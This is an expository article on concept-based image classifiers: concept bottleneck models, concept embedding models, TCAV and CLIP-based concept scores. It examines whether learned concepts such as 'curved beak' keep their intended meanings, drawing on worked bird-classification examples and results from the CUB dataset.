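# Concept embeddings in image classifiers and whether learned concepts keep their intended meanings

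## How image classifiers use named concepts

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as a species of bird. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the class from the pixels through a long series of unnamed intermediate numbers. A concept-based classifier adds a step that people can read. It first estimates concepts, which are properties a person could name and check in the picture, such as "red wing" or "curved beak", and then predicts the class from those estimates. The classifier may represent each concept as a single number, called a concept score, or as a vector (an ordered list of numbers), called a concept embedding.

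*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes two practical promises of using named concepts: a person can inspect a decision through the concepts that produced it, and can correct the decision by correcting the concepts. Interest in the main design has grown fast. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed just over 100 papers on it, 2 from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

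### From pixels to a class

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. A convolutional neural network slides small filters across that grid and writes the results into a new grid, then repeats the process many times. The grids get coarser, while the list of numbers at each position gets longer. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a 50-layer network, usually called ResNet-50, that shrinks an image of 224 by 224 pixels in stages to a grid of 7 by 7. Each of the 49 positions then holds a feature vector of 2,048 numbers.

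The same block of numbers also makes 2,048 feature maps, each 7 by 7. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, treat each map as a record of where one visual pattern occurs. To reach a class, the network averages each map down to one number, $F_k$ for map $k$, and this step throws the positions away. A final layer computes a weighted sum for every class $c$:

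$$S_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} F_k$$

The softmax function takes the exponential of each of these totals and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the filters and weights to reduce a class loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class.

Vision transformers produce a grid of vectors differently. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that their method works very well for classification, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the steps. The network cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and maps that list to a vector. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-pixel image gives 196 patches. Layers of self-attention, an operation that mixes information between vectors, then update all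 the patch vectors together. An extra vector, the class token, collects the information that the final layer uses to classify the image.

In a transformer, the vector over a bird's beak contains information from every other patch of the image. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a single position in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, can likewise draw on most or all of the image. A vector "at the beak" may therefore carry information about the wing or the branch the bird is sitting on.

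### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the main design its name and standard form. Systems from 2009 already recognised faces and animals from named attributes, but networks that predicted the class directly from pixels soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed that a modern network could predict concepts first, then use them to predict the class, and still achieve competitive accuracy.

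A concept bottleneck model (CBM) consists of two functions. The concept predictor $g$ takes an image $x$ and produces $k$ concept scores. The class predictor $f$ takes those scores and produces a class, so the whole prediction is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The function $g$ is usually a large network such as ResNet-50, while $f$ is often a single layer of weights that a person can read. The concept scores are called a "bottleneck" because $f$ has no other access to the image. A CBM therefore works well only if its concepts capture everything in the image that bears on the class. If two species differ only in a feature that is not among the concepts, a faithful CBM can't separate them.

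An ordinary network needs few changes to use named concepts. The designer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a concept loss that penalises each unit when its score differs from the concept's label. For a yes-or-no concept with label $c_j$ and score $\hat{c}_j$, the usual penalty is $-\log \hat{c}_j$ when the concept is present and $-\log(1-\hat{c}_j)$ when it is absent. Each training image therefore needs a class label and a label for every concept.

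Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the concept loss $L_C$ with the class loss $L_Y$. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict concepts from images while $f$ learns to predict classes from the true concept labels, and the two meet only at test time. Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, but then fits $f$ on the scores that $g$ actually produces, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

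$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x), c_j\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count against the class. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model turns into an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer in the middle. As $\lambda$ grows very large, it approaches the sequential model.

The choice of training method affects what the concept units represent as well as the classifier's accuracy. Under independent and sequential training, the class loss doesn't update $g$, so the "curved beak" unit is trained only on the "curved beak" labels. Under joint training, the class loss also updates $g$, so the unit's output can differ from its label where that helps identify the species.

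### One bird, three scores

Suppose a photograph shows a brown thrasher, a songbird with a curved beak and a streaked breast, and that a small concept bottleneck model (CBM) covers three concepts and three species. (The numbers here are invented.) The concept predictor first produces unbounded numbers called logits, here −1.4 for "curved beak", −2.2 for "red wing" and 2.2 for "streaked breast". The sigmoid function, $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, converts them to scores between 0 and 1, in this case 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, so the model wrongly gives "curved beak" a low score.

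The class predictor multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

| Species | Weight for curved beak | Weight for red wing | Weight for streaked breast | Total | Probability | Total with beak set to 1 | Probability with beak set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown thrasher | 4 | −2 | 2 | 2.4 | 33% | 5.6 | 98% |
| Song sparrow | −2 | −1 | 4 | 3.1 | 66% | 1.5 | 2% |
| Red-winged blackbird | −1 | 5 | −2 | −1.5 | 1% | −2.3 | under 1% |

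The model picks the sparrow because the streaked breast adds 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 to the sparrow's total and the low score for a curved beak subtracts almost nothing. If a birdwatcher sees that the beak is curved and changes that score from 0.2 to 1, the totals change and the model picks the thrasher with 98%. This kind of change, called an intervention, needs no retraining and can also be used to answer "what if" questions about the model. An intervention changes only a value inside the model, so it does not require that the concept cause the class, as Koh and colleagues stress.

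The scores in this example are soft, which means the class predictor receives the probabilities themselves, whereas a hard model passes on only zeros and ones. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes the usual conversion, which applies a threshold to each independent concept and picks the most probable of any mutually exclusive concepts, such as wing colours. With a threshold of 0.5, the thrasher's scores become 0, 0 and 1, and the sparrow's probability rises from 66% to 88% because the conversion removes the remaining uncertainty about the beak. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez keep that uncertainty in their hard models by averaging the class prediction over the possible combinations of zeros and ones, weighted by the probability of each combination.

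Hard models, which use binary concept values, often classify less accurately than soft ones, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) attributes the loss to the information that binary values discard. Soft scores can carry information unrelated to the concept they are meant to measure, a problem known as leakage. For example, the difference between beak scores of 0.2 and 0.3 can carry information about the species that has nothing to do with beaks.

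### The CUB bird photographs

Much of the evidence about concept models comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes its 11,788 Flickr photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 photographs for most species. The attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds. They are organised into 28 groups, such as belly colour with its 15 options, which expand into 312 yes-or-no attributes. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the attributes. Five workers also marked the position and visibility of 15 body parts in each image, and the dataset records the median position of each part. CUB is so useful here because researchers can use these positions to check whether a beak concept responds to the part of the image where the beak is.

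Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some CUB photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large collection on which most vision networks first train. A network may therefore have already trained on some of the test photographs.

Single workers had labelled the attributes, and their labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote within that species. They kept the 112 attributes present in at least 10 species. On the resulting data, an ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of test images, compared with 19.9% for the joint CBM, 24.0% for the independent one and 24.3% for the sequential one. Average concept error was between 3.1% and 3.4% for all three CBMs. Joint training recovered most of the accuracy that the other two CBMs lost, but it also left the model free to shift its concepts away from their intended meanings.

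When Koh and colleagues intervened by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels, as a stand-in for an expert, the order reversed and the independent model gained the most. Part of the reason may be technical. In their sequential and joint bird models, the class predictor takes logits as input. Logits have no natural value for "definitely present", so the researchers used the 95th percentile of the training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A joint model that used probabilities instead responded better to correction, but its error without correction rose to 22.4%. The experiment also favoured interventions, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour concept at once.

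### Comparing images with text

Concept labels take a lot of work to collect. Annotators gave 28 answers for each photograph in CUB, or about 330,000 in all, and CUB is small by current standards. Many later methods avoid this work by using a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text together. The best-known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

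CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. The model compares an image with a text by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each batch of $N$ images and their $N$ texts, training adjusts the encoders to raise the similarity of the $N$ matching pairs and lower that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs.

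Once trained, CLIP can classify images without labelled examples. A user writes one phrase per class, such as "A photo of a robin", and CLIP computes the similarity of the image to every phrase, scales the results and applies a softmax. On ImageNet this reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, which trained on 1.28 million labelled images. If the phrases describe concepts instead of classes, the similarity between a photograph and "a bird with a curved beak" can serve as a concept score without anyone labelling images for that concept.

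It is less clear what that score measures. CLIP is trained to match whole images with whole texts, and nothing in that training ties the words "curved beak" to the pixels of a beak. Words can also be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues note that ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and that the text encoder cannot distinguish them from the word "crane" alone.

### Seeing where a score comes from

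A natural check is to ask which part of the image raised a score. Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, answers with a heat map. Let $y$ be the output of interest and $A^k$ the $k$-th feature map in the last convolutional layer. The method computes how much $y$ would change with a small change at each position of $A^k$, and averages those gradients over the $Z$ positions to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

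$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The output $y$ is usually a class score, but any output with a gradient works, so the same steps can produce a map for "curved beak". Bright cells mark positions whose features raise the score. The map is only as fine as the feature grid. On ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid, each cell corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square, which may be larger than the beak. Each position's features also depend on a wide area of the image, so a bright cell over the beak is good evidence, but not proof, that the beak's shape produced the score.

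Within a year of the original paper, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) questioned whether concept scores track the concepts they are named after. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field still judges these models mostly by concept accuracy and class accuracy. A concept error of 3% on CUB is weak evidence that the scores track their concepts, because every bird of a species carries the same labels. A model could recognise the species from its plumage and get "curved beak" right without using the beak at all. A birdwatcher who then corrected the score would be changing a number that the class predictor had learned to treat as evidence of plumage. Both promises of the design depend on the "curved beak" score tracking curved beaks, which accuracy alone does not establish.

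## What a concept embedding is

Researchers use the term "concept embedding" for three things: a fixed direction inside a trained network, a vector that a network computes for each image and concept, and the vector that CLIP's text encoder produces for a phrase. With a fixed direction or a phrase, each image gets one number per concept that a person can read. A vector computed for each image can hold much more information than the score displayed beside it.

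### A fixed direction in a trained network

Each layer of a trained network turns an image into a vector $z$. To look for "striped" in a layer, a researcher can search for a direction along which striped images lie further out than other images. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021) writes the resulting test as

$$\langle v_c, z \rangle > t_c$$

where $v_c$ is the concept's vector, $t_c$ is a threshold, and the angle brackets mean the dot product (multiply matching entries and add the results). The vector $v_c$ is the same for every image. The researcher adds it after training and changes nothing in the network, so finding a "striped" direction does not show that the network uses stripes to recognise anything.

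Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced a method called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors", in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. The method records one layer's output for both sets and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards the side with the concept images. For some concepts, 30 pictures from an image search engine were enough.

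To see whether the network's decision depends on that direction, TCAV asks what a small step along it would do. Let $f(x)$ be the layer's output for image $x$, and let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, up to the logit for class $k$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is

$$S_{c,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_c$$

and the TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra logit in 90% of zebra photographs. The score counts only signs, so a strong effect and a faint one look alike.

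Any set of images yields a vector, even images with nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer, this filter removed "dotted", which had seemed important for zebras. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of the vector falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images.

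Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV where they had a good idea of the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written across each picture, and varied how often the word was correct. They then tested the networks on pictures without words to see which had depended on them, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched the results. Fifty people looked at heat maps for two of the networks (neither kind of map was Grad-CAM) and correctly identified whether the picture or the word mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

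That is good evidence for TCAV in a case where the experimenters could separate the concept from its rival, which is rarely possible with ordinary photographs. *Probing the Probes* (2025) built classifiers designed to exploit spurious correlations and found them almost as accurate as standard ones. So even if a "striped" vector separates its example images well, it may partly represent the grass zebras stand on.

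TCAV flattens a whole layer into one vector and gives one answer per image. Net2Vec, the method of Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, gives an answer at every position of the feature grid. With $A^k$ as the $k$-th feature map, it computes

$$M_{ij}(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{1}\big[A^k_{ij}(x) > T_k\big]\Big)$$

Here $T_k$ is the level that only the top 0.5% of map $k$'s values exceed, and the bracket equals 1 above that level and 0 below it. The weights $w$, one per feature map, are the concept's embedding. Training adjusts them until the positions where $M$ exceeds one half match outlines that people drew around the concept. A variant for whole images first averages each map over all positions and needs only a yes-or-no label per image.

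Fong and Vedaldi found that single feature maps mostly don't represent single concepts. Depending on the layer, a weighted combination of maps did at least as well as the best single map for 76% to 92% of the 682 concepts with outlines. The exceptions had few examples or covered less than 1% of the image on average, so the result may not hold for small parts such as beaks.

The two ways of training also gave "dog" different neighbours. The closest concepts were cat (cosine similarity 0.81) and horse (0.73) when training used outlines, but muzzle (0.73) and paw (0.65) when it used image labels. This is probably because muzzles and paws appear in the same photographs as dogs, and an image label does not distinguish the dog from whatever else is in the photograph.

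### A vector for each image and concept

Researchers introduced concept embedding models because a concept bottleneck model loses accuracy when its concept list is incomplete. One fix is a "hybrid" model, which adds unlabelled numbers to the bottleneck. The class predictor can then rely on those numbers, so correcting a concept has little effect. In *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues instead added the extra capacity to the concepts themselves.

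For each concept $i$, their concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the image, each with $m$ numbers: a "present" vector $c_i^+$ and an "absent" vector $c_i^-$. It computes both for every image, whatever the image shows. A scoring layer, with the same weights for all concepts, reads the two vectors together and produces the probability that the concept is present:

$$p_i = \sigma\big(w \cdot [c_i^+, c_i^-] + b\big)$$

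The model then mixes the two vectors in proportion to that probability:

$$c_i = p_i\, c_i^+ + (1-p_i)\, c_i^-$$

The class predictor, a single linear layer, receives the mixed vectors of all concepts joined end to end. On CUB, with 112 concepts and 16 numbers for each, it receives 1,792 numbers, while the user sees 112 probabilities. Training minimises a class loss and a concept loss together, as in the joint concept bottleneck model. The concept labels constrain only $p_i$, one number computed from the two vectors, and the class loss is free to shape the rest. (Some later methods compute per-image vectors without any concept labels.)

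Take the brown thrasher again, whose beak the model wrongly scored as probably not curved, and let the vectors have two numbers each. (These values are invented too.) The present vector for "curved beak" is (2, 1) and the absent vector is (1, 3). The scoring layer has weights 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.8 and no constant term, so the logit is 0.5 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4 and the probability is 0.2. The mixed vector is

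$$0.2 \times (2, 1) + 0.8 \times (1, 3) = (1.2,\ 2.6)$$

A birdwatcher who sees the curved beak sets the probability to 1, and the mixed vector becomes (2, 1). This intervention replaces a mostly "absent" vector with the "present" one, which the model still computes from the photograph. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model that uses probabilities, the same intervention replaces the score with 1, whatever the photograph.

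Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections worked better if the model was also trained with them. Their procedure, RandInt, randomly replaces predicted probabilities with the true labels during training. In their experiments, it replaced each one 25% of the time. Correcting one concept still doesn't change the others, because a CEM computes each probability separately. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a variant that links the probabilities, so correcting one concept also updates the others.

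The 2022 experiments compared the CEM with an ordinary network, with concept bottleneck models that passed on hard or soft scores, and with the hybrid. These are the class accuracies on four of the five tasks:

| Task | No concepts | Hard scores | Soft scores | Hybrid | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (synthetic) | 99.3% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Dot (synthetic) | 97.6% | 48.0% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
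| CUB birds | 73.4% | 67.1% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| CelebA faces | 26.8% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |

The set of concepts in the CelebA task was deliberately incomplete. The researchers took eight yes-or-no attributes of celebrity photographs, made each of the 256 combinations a class, and gave the models only six of the attributes as concepts. A model that predicted all six correctly would still have four classes to choose from.

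Interventions had more mixed results. On CelebA, the CEM gained far more from corrections than models with scalar scores did. On CUB, where the concept list was complete, jointly and independently trained models with soft scores tended to gain more from correct interventions than the CEM did, but they lost accuracy faster when the corrections were wrong. The case for vectors is therefore strongest when the concept list is incomplete.

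### The same score with different embeddings

Suppose a second photograph has the present vector (2, 0) and the absent vector (3, 3) for "curved beak". The scoring layer from the thrasher example gives 0.5 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4 again, so the user sees the same 20%. Suppose also that the class predictor's weights for "brown thrasher" on this concept's two numbers are 1 and −1.

| | First photograph | Second photograph |
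|---|---|---|
| Displayed score | 20% | 20% |
| Mixed vector | (1.2, 2.6) | (2.8, 2.4) |
| Contribution to the thrasher's total | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| Displayed score after correction | 100% | 100% |
| Vector after correction | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Contribution after correction | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The same displayed score counts against the thrasher in one photograph and for it in the other, and the effects still differ after the birdwatcher corrects both scores. The scoring layer reduces four numbers to one, so many different pairs of vectors produce the same score, and the class predictor can use the differences between those pairs.

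Trained models do contain such differences. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the embeddings for "has white wings", the images separated into those with the concept and those without, and within each group birds of the same species lay close together. In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a vector through a few active features, to show that a CEM's embeddings can encode finer concepts that nobody had labelled. For example, a model may separate onions from carrots within "contains vegetables". Hill and colleagues turn these finer distinctions into new concepts that a user can see and correct.

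The XOR task in the table above shows that the information can also have little to do with the concept. Its inputs are two numbers, its two concepts are "the first number is above one half" and "the second number is above one half", and the class is 1 when exactly one of them holds. The class predictor adds a contribution from the first concept's vector to a contribution from the second's. If each vector depended only on its own number, the totals for "both" and "neither" would have the same sum as the totals for "only the first" and "only the second", so no threshold could separate the first pair of cases from the second. The CEM was right 99% of the time, so at least one concept's vector must have held information about the other number.

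Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion from their embeddings. To compute their alignment score, they grouped images by their embedding for a concept and checked whether the images in each group shared that concept's label. On CUB, the CEM scored 86, against 81 for soft scores, but a network trained without concept labels scored 82. They attribute this to many CUB concepts occurring only in particular species. A high alignment score on CUB, like high concept accuracy, is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents white wings rather than the birds that have them.

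*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, points out that information outside the concepts stays in the vectors even after someone corrects every concept. The paper instead gives each concept two fixed vectors, one for present and one for absent, and adds an adjustment to each that varies by image. The adjustment shrinks as the model becomes less certain about the concept. Saralajew and colleagues have since measured how much class information CEM embeddings hold beyond the displayed scores.

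### Text vectors in CLIP's space

With CLIP, the concept vector is the text vector $E_T(t)$ of a phrase $t$, and the concept score is its cosine similarity with the image vector $E_I(x)$:

$$s_t(x) = \frac{\langle E_I(x), E_T(t) \rangle}{\lVert E_I(x) \rVert \, \lVert E_T(t) \rVert}$$

The text vector is fixed, like a concept activation vector, but it comes from words. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues ran ImageNet photographs through CLIP and a second network, then fitted a linear layer that maps the second network's image vectors into CLIP's space. A phrase such as "red food" can then serve as a concept vector for a network that never trained on text.

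Moayeri and colleagues used this to build a concept bottleneck model on RIVAL10, a dataset with 28 labelled attributes, without training on the attribute labels. The model classified 93.8% of images correctly, close to the 94.5% that a linear classifier reached from the true attributes. The attribute scores were only fairly good, since an image with an attribute scored higher than an image without it about 80% of the time on average. Class accuracy may have been high because the scores also held information about the class, but the experiment did not test this.

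A cosine score treats each phrase separately. Sparse decomposition instead asks which short list of phrases, added together, best reproduces the image's vector. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, collect the text vectors of 15,000 common words and two-word phrases as the columns of a matrix $C$. For an image vector $z$ they solve

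$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; \lVert Cw - z \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. They first subtract the average image vector from each image's vector and the average text vector from each phrase's vector, because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space.

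A concept's weight in this sum depends on the other concepts in the vocabulary. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the image vector is (0.8, 0.6), "beak" is (1, 0) and "branch" is (0, 1), with $\lambda = 0.2$. The best weights are 0.6 for "beak" and 0.4 for "branch". If we add "perched bird" at (0.8, 0.6), it gets a weight of 0.8 and the other two weights fall to zero, although the image and the cosine scores for "beak" and "branch" are unchanged. A zero weight for "beak" therefore does not mean that the image lacks a beak.

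Bhalla and colleagues' decompositions typically used 5 to 20 phrases and kept much of CLIP's classification accuracy. Setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero on CelebA lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, but accuracy on gender only from 97% to 96%. However, the phrases reproduced the image vectors poorly, often no better than a vocabulary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues believe the missing part is mostly meaningless "noise", though some of it is clearly meaningful, since their vocabulary had no good short phrase for many animal species and adding the ImageNet class names improved accuracy a good deal.

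*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) describes another common way to find the short list, orthogonal matching pursuit. This procedure picks the concept vector best aligned with the image vector, refits the weights of all the concepts picked so far, subtracts their weighted sum from the image vector, and repeats the search on the remainder. Because it treats all concepts alike, it can pick both "animal" and "vehicle" for a photograph of a cat. Nguyen and colleagues restrict each step to the children of the previously picked concept, such as from "animal" to "mammal" to "cat", and this recovered the correct concepts more often on three image datasets. They made each concept vector by averaging the CLIP image vectors for a class, so CLIP's space can also hold concept vectors made from examples.

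### How the three compare

| | Fixed direction | Concept embedding model | CLIP text vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the vector | A linear classifier fitted to example images | The network, from each image | The text encoder, from a phrase |
| Same for every image? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Concept score | Dot product with the layer's output | Probability computed from the present and absent vectors | Cosine similarity, or a weight in a sparse sum |
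| Human input | Example images or outlines | Concept labels for the training images | A word or phrase |
| What the class predictor receives | The network's usual features, since the vector is only a test | The mixed vector | The score, if someone builds a classifier on it |

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods in one notation. It separates a concept's representation, which may be a vector, from its activation, a single number between 0 and 1. The class predictor receives the activations in a concept bottleneck model and the representations in a concept embedding model.

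By that definition, Koh and colleagues' bird models that passed logits to the class predictor were already embedding models, with vectors of length one. A user can calculate the logit from the displayed probability, because each probability corresponds to exactly one logit. If a concept's vector has two or more numbers, the probability isn't enough to determine it.

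## What keeping an intended meaning requires

A concept's intended meaning is the property its name refers to, or the one the person who specified it had in mind. A model can depart from that meaning in several ways, and a test that detects one may miss the others. The table lists five separate requirements, using "curved beak" as the example.

| Requirement | What it means for a "curved beak" score |
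|---|---|
| Agreement with concept labels | The score is high for images labelled "curved beak" and low for the rest |
| Reliance on the right visual evidence | The score depends on the shape of the beak, which is what a person would look at |
| Selective drop | Covering the beak lowers this score and leaves the scores for wings and breast alone |
| No unrelated information | The score, or the vector behind it, reveals no more about the bird than a curved beak would |
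| Recognisability | People who see what the concept responds to can tell that it is curved beaks |

### Meeting one requirement and failing another

Agreement with labels is the easiest requirement to check, but a model that recognises CUB's species by their plumage can match the "curved beak" labels without using the beak. Its "curved beak" score then depends on proxy evidence, which is image evidence that tends to occur with the concept and is used in its place. The score lacks grounding, meaning that it does not depend on the evidence a person would use.

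Grounding and selective drop are different properties, so heat maps and tests that cover part of the image can't replace each other. Suppose a model computes one number for beak evidence and one for plumage evidence, and outputs the larger as its "curved beak" score. For a thrasher with 0.9 for the beak and 0.8 for the plumage, the score is 0.9. Small changes to the beak evidence alter the score and small changes to the plumage evidence don't, so a heat map based on gradients would highlight the beak. But if someone covers the beak, the score only falls to 0.8. Now suppose another model's "curved beak" score depends on the beak's colour and not its shape. Covering the beak lowers that score sharply and leaves the other concept scores unchanged, although the model never used curvature.

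A score can match its labels perfectly and still carry a good deal of extra information. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues constructed such a case from 3,000 generated examples with five yes-or-no concepts. They gave each concept a "pure" score, drawn at random between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. For the "impure" version, they cut each range into 16 slices about 0.003 wide, one for every combination of the other four concepts, and drew the score from the matching slice. An impure score of 0.967 means "present", and its exact value also reveals the other four concepts. Both versions predict the concept without error, and a user who sees "97%" cannot tell which one produced it.

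Deciding which information is "unrelated" to a concept takes care, because real concepts occur together. For example, a curved beak is evidence of a bird's species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore compare how well a learned concept predicts the other concepts with how well its true label predicts them. If the learned concept predicts them better, they count the excess as impurity, and they found that training with concept labels may not be enough to remove it.

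Researchers disagree about whether a model should meet this requirement in full. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is benign, and often necessary for an accurate model that people can correct, because real concept lists are usually incomplete. That is a reasonable argument about usefulness, but a "curved beak" vector that also encodes plumage still doesn't mean only "curved beak", so a designer who accepts the leakage gives up some meaning for accuracy.

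A concept could meet the other four requirements and still be of little use to people who don't recognise it. Recognisability depends on the viewer. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which most patients would not understand. Even everyday concepts can be hard to spot in a picture. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), 125 Mechanical Turk workers recognised 72% of the concepts per image when an explanation used 8 concepts and 57% when it used 32.

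### Why class labels cannot fix a concept's meaning

Many models learn their concepts without any concept labels. Training then only checks whether the class predictor $f$, applied to the output of the concept predictor $g$, gives the right class. For any invertible transformation $T$ of the concepts,

$$f(g(x)) = (f \circ T^{-1})\big(T(g(x))\big)$$

The right-hand side describes a different model, whose concept predictor outputs the transformed concepts $T(g(x))$ and whose class predictor undoes $T$ before applying $f$. Both models make the same class predictions, so the class loss cannot distinguish them.

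Suppose each training photograph shows either a zebra on savanna or a horse in a meadow. One model has a stripes score $s$ and a savanna score $v$, and classifies a photograph as a zebra when the total $3s + v - 2$ is positive. Let $T$ replace the two scores with their half-sum $a = (s+v)/2$ and half-difference $d = (s-v)/2$. Since $s = a + d$ and $v = a - d$, the total equals $4a + 2d - 2$.

| Photograph | Stripes | Savanna | Half-sum | Half-difference | Zebra total from either pair |
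|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on savanna | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Horse in a meadow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Zebra in a zoo | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Horse on savanna | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Both models give the same totals for every possible photograph, including kinds that never appeared in training, so class accuracy cannot distinguish the model with readable concepts from the one whose concepts blend stripes with scenery. $T$ could also swap the two scores, so that a unit named "stripes" measures savanna.

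This argument assumes that one part of the model can compute the transformed concepts and the other can undo $T$. A large network can usually compute them, and a single layer of weights can undo any invertible linear $T$. A designer can rule out some transformations by restricting the class predictor, for example by allowing only a few nonzero weights per class, but this helps only if the restriction happens to favour the intended concepts.

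The training set contains only the first two kinds of photograph in the table, and in those, stripes and savanna always take the same value, so the totals $4s - 2$ and $4v - 2$ both fit the labels perfectly. For a new photograph of a zebra in a zoo, however, the first gives 2 and the second gives −2. Class accuracy on zoo photographs would therefore reveal a model that uses only savanna, but it would not reveal the model with the half-sum.

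In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) say that a model has the "intended semantics" if it meets two conditions. Each learned concept must match one true concept, although the concepts may be reordered and their values renamed one for one. The class predictor must then undo those changes before applying the right rule. Under this definition, the stripes and savanna units can be swapped, as long as someone then works out which is which, but they can't be blended. Bortolotti and colleagues call a model that fits the labels perfectly without the intended semantics a joint reasoning shortcut.

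The main example from Bortolotti and colleagues uses pairs of handwritten digits, labeled by whether their sum is odd. A model can get every label right by learning only whether each digit is odd, which merges 2, 4 and 6 into one value. On a version with only a few digits, they counted 64 wrong solutions when the model received the rule in advance, and about 100,000 when it had to learn the rule too.

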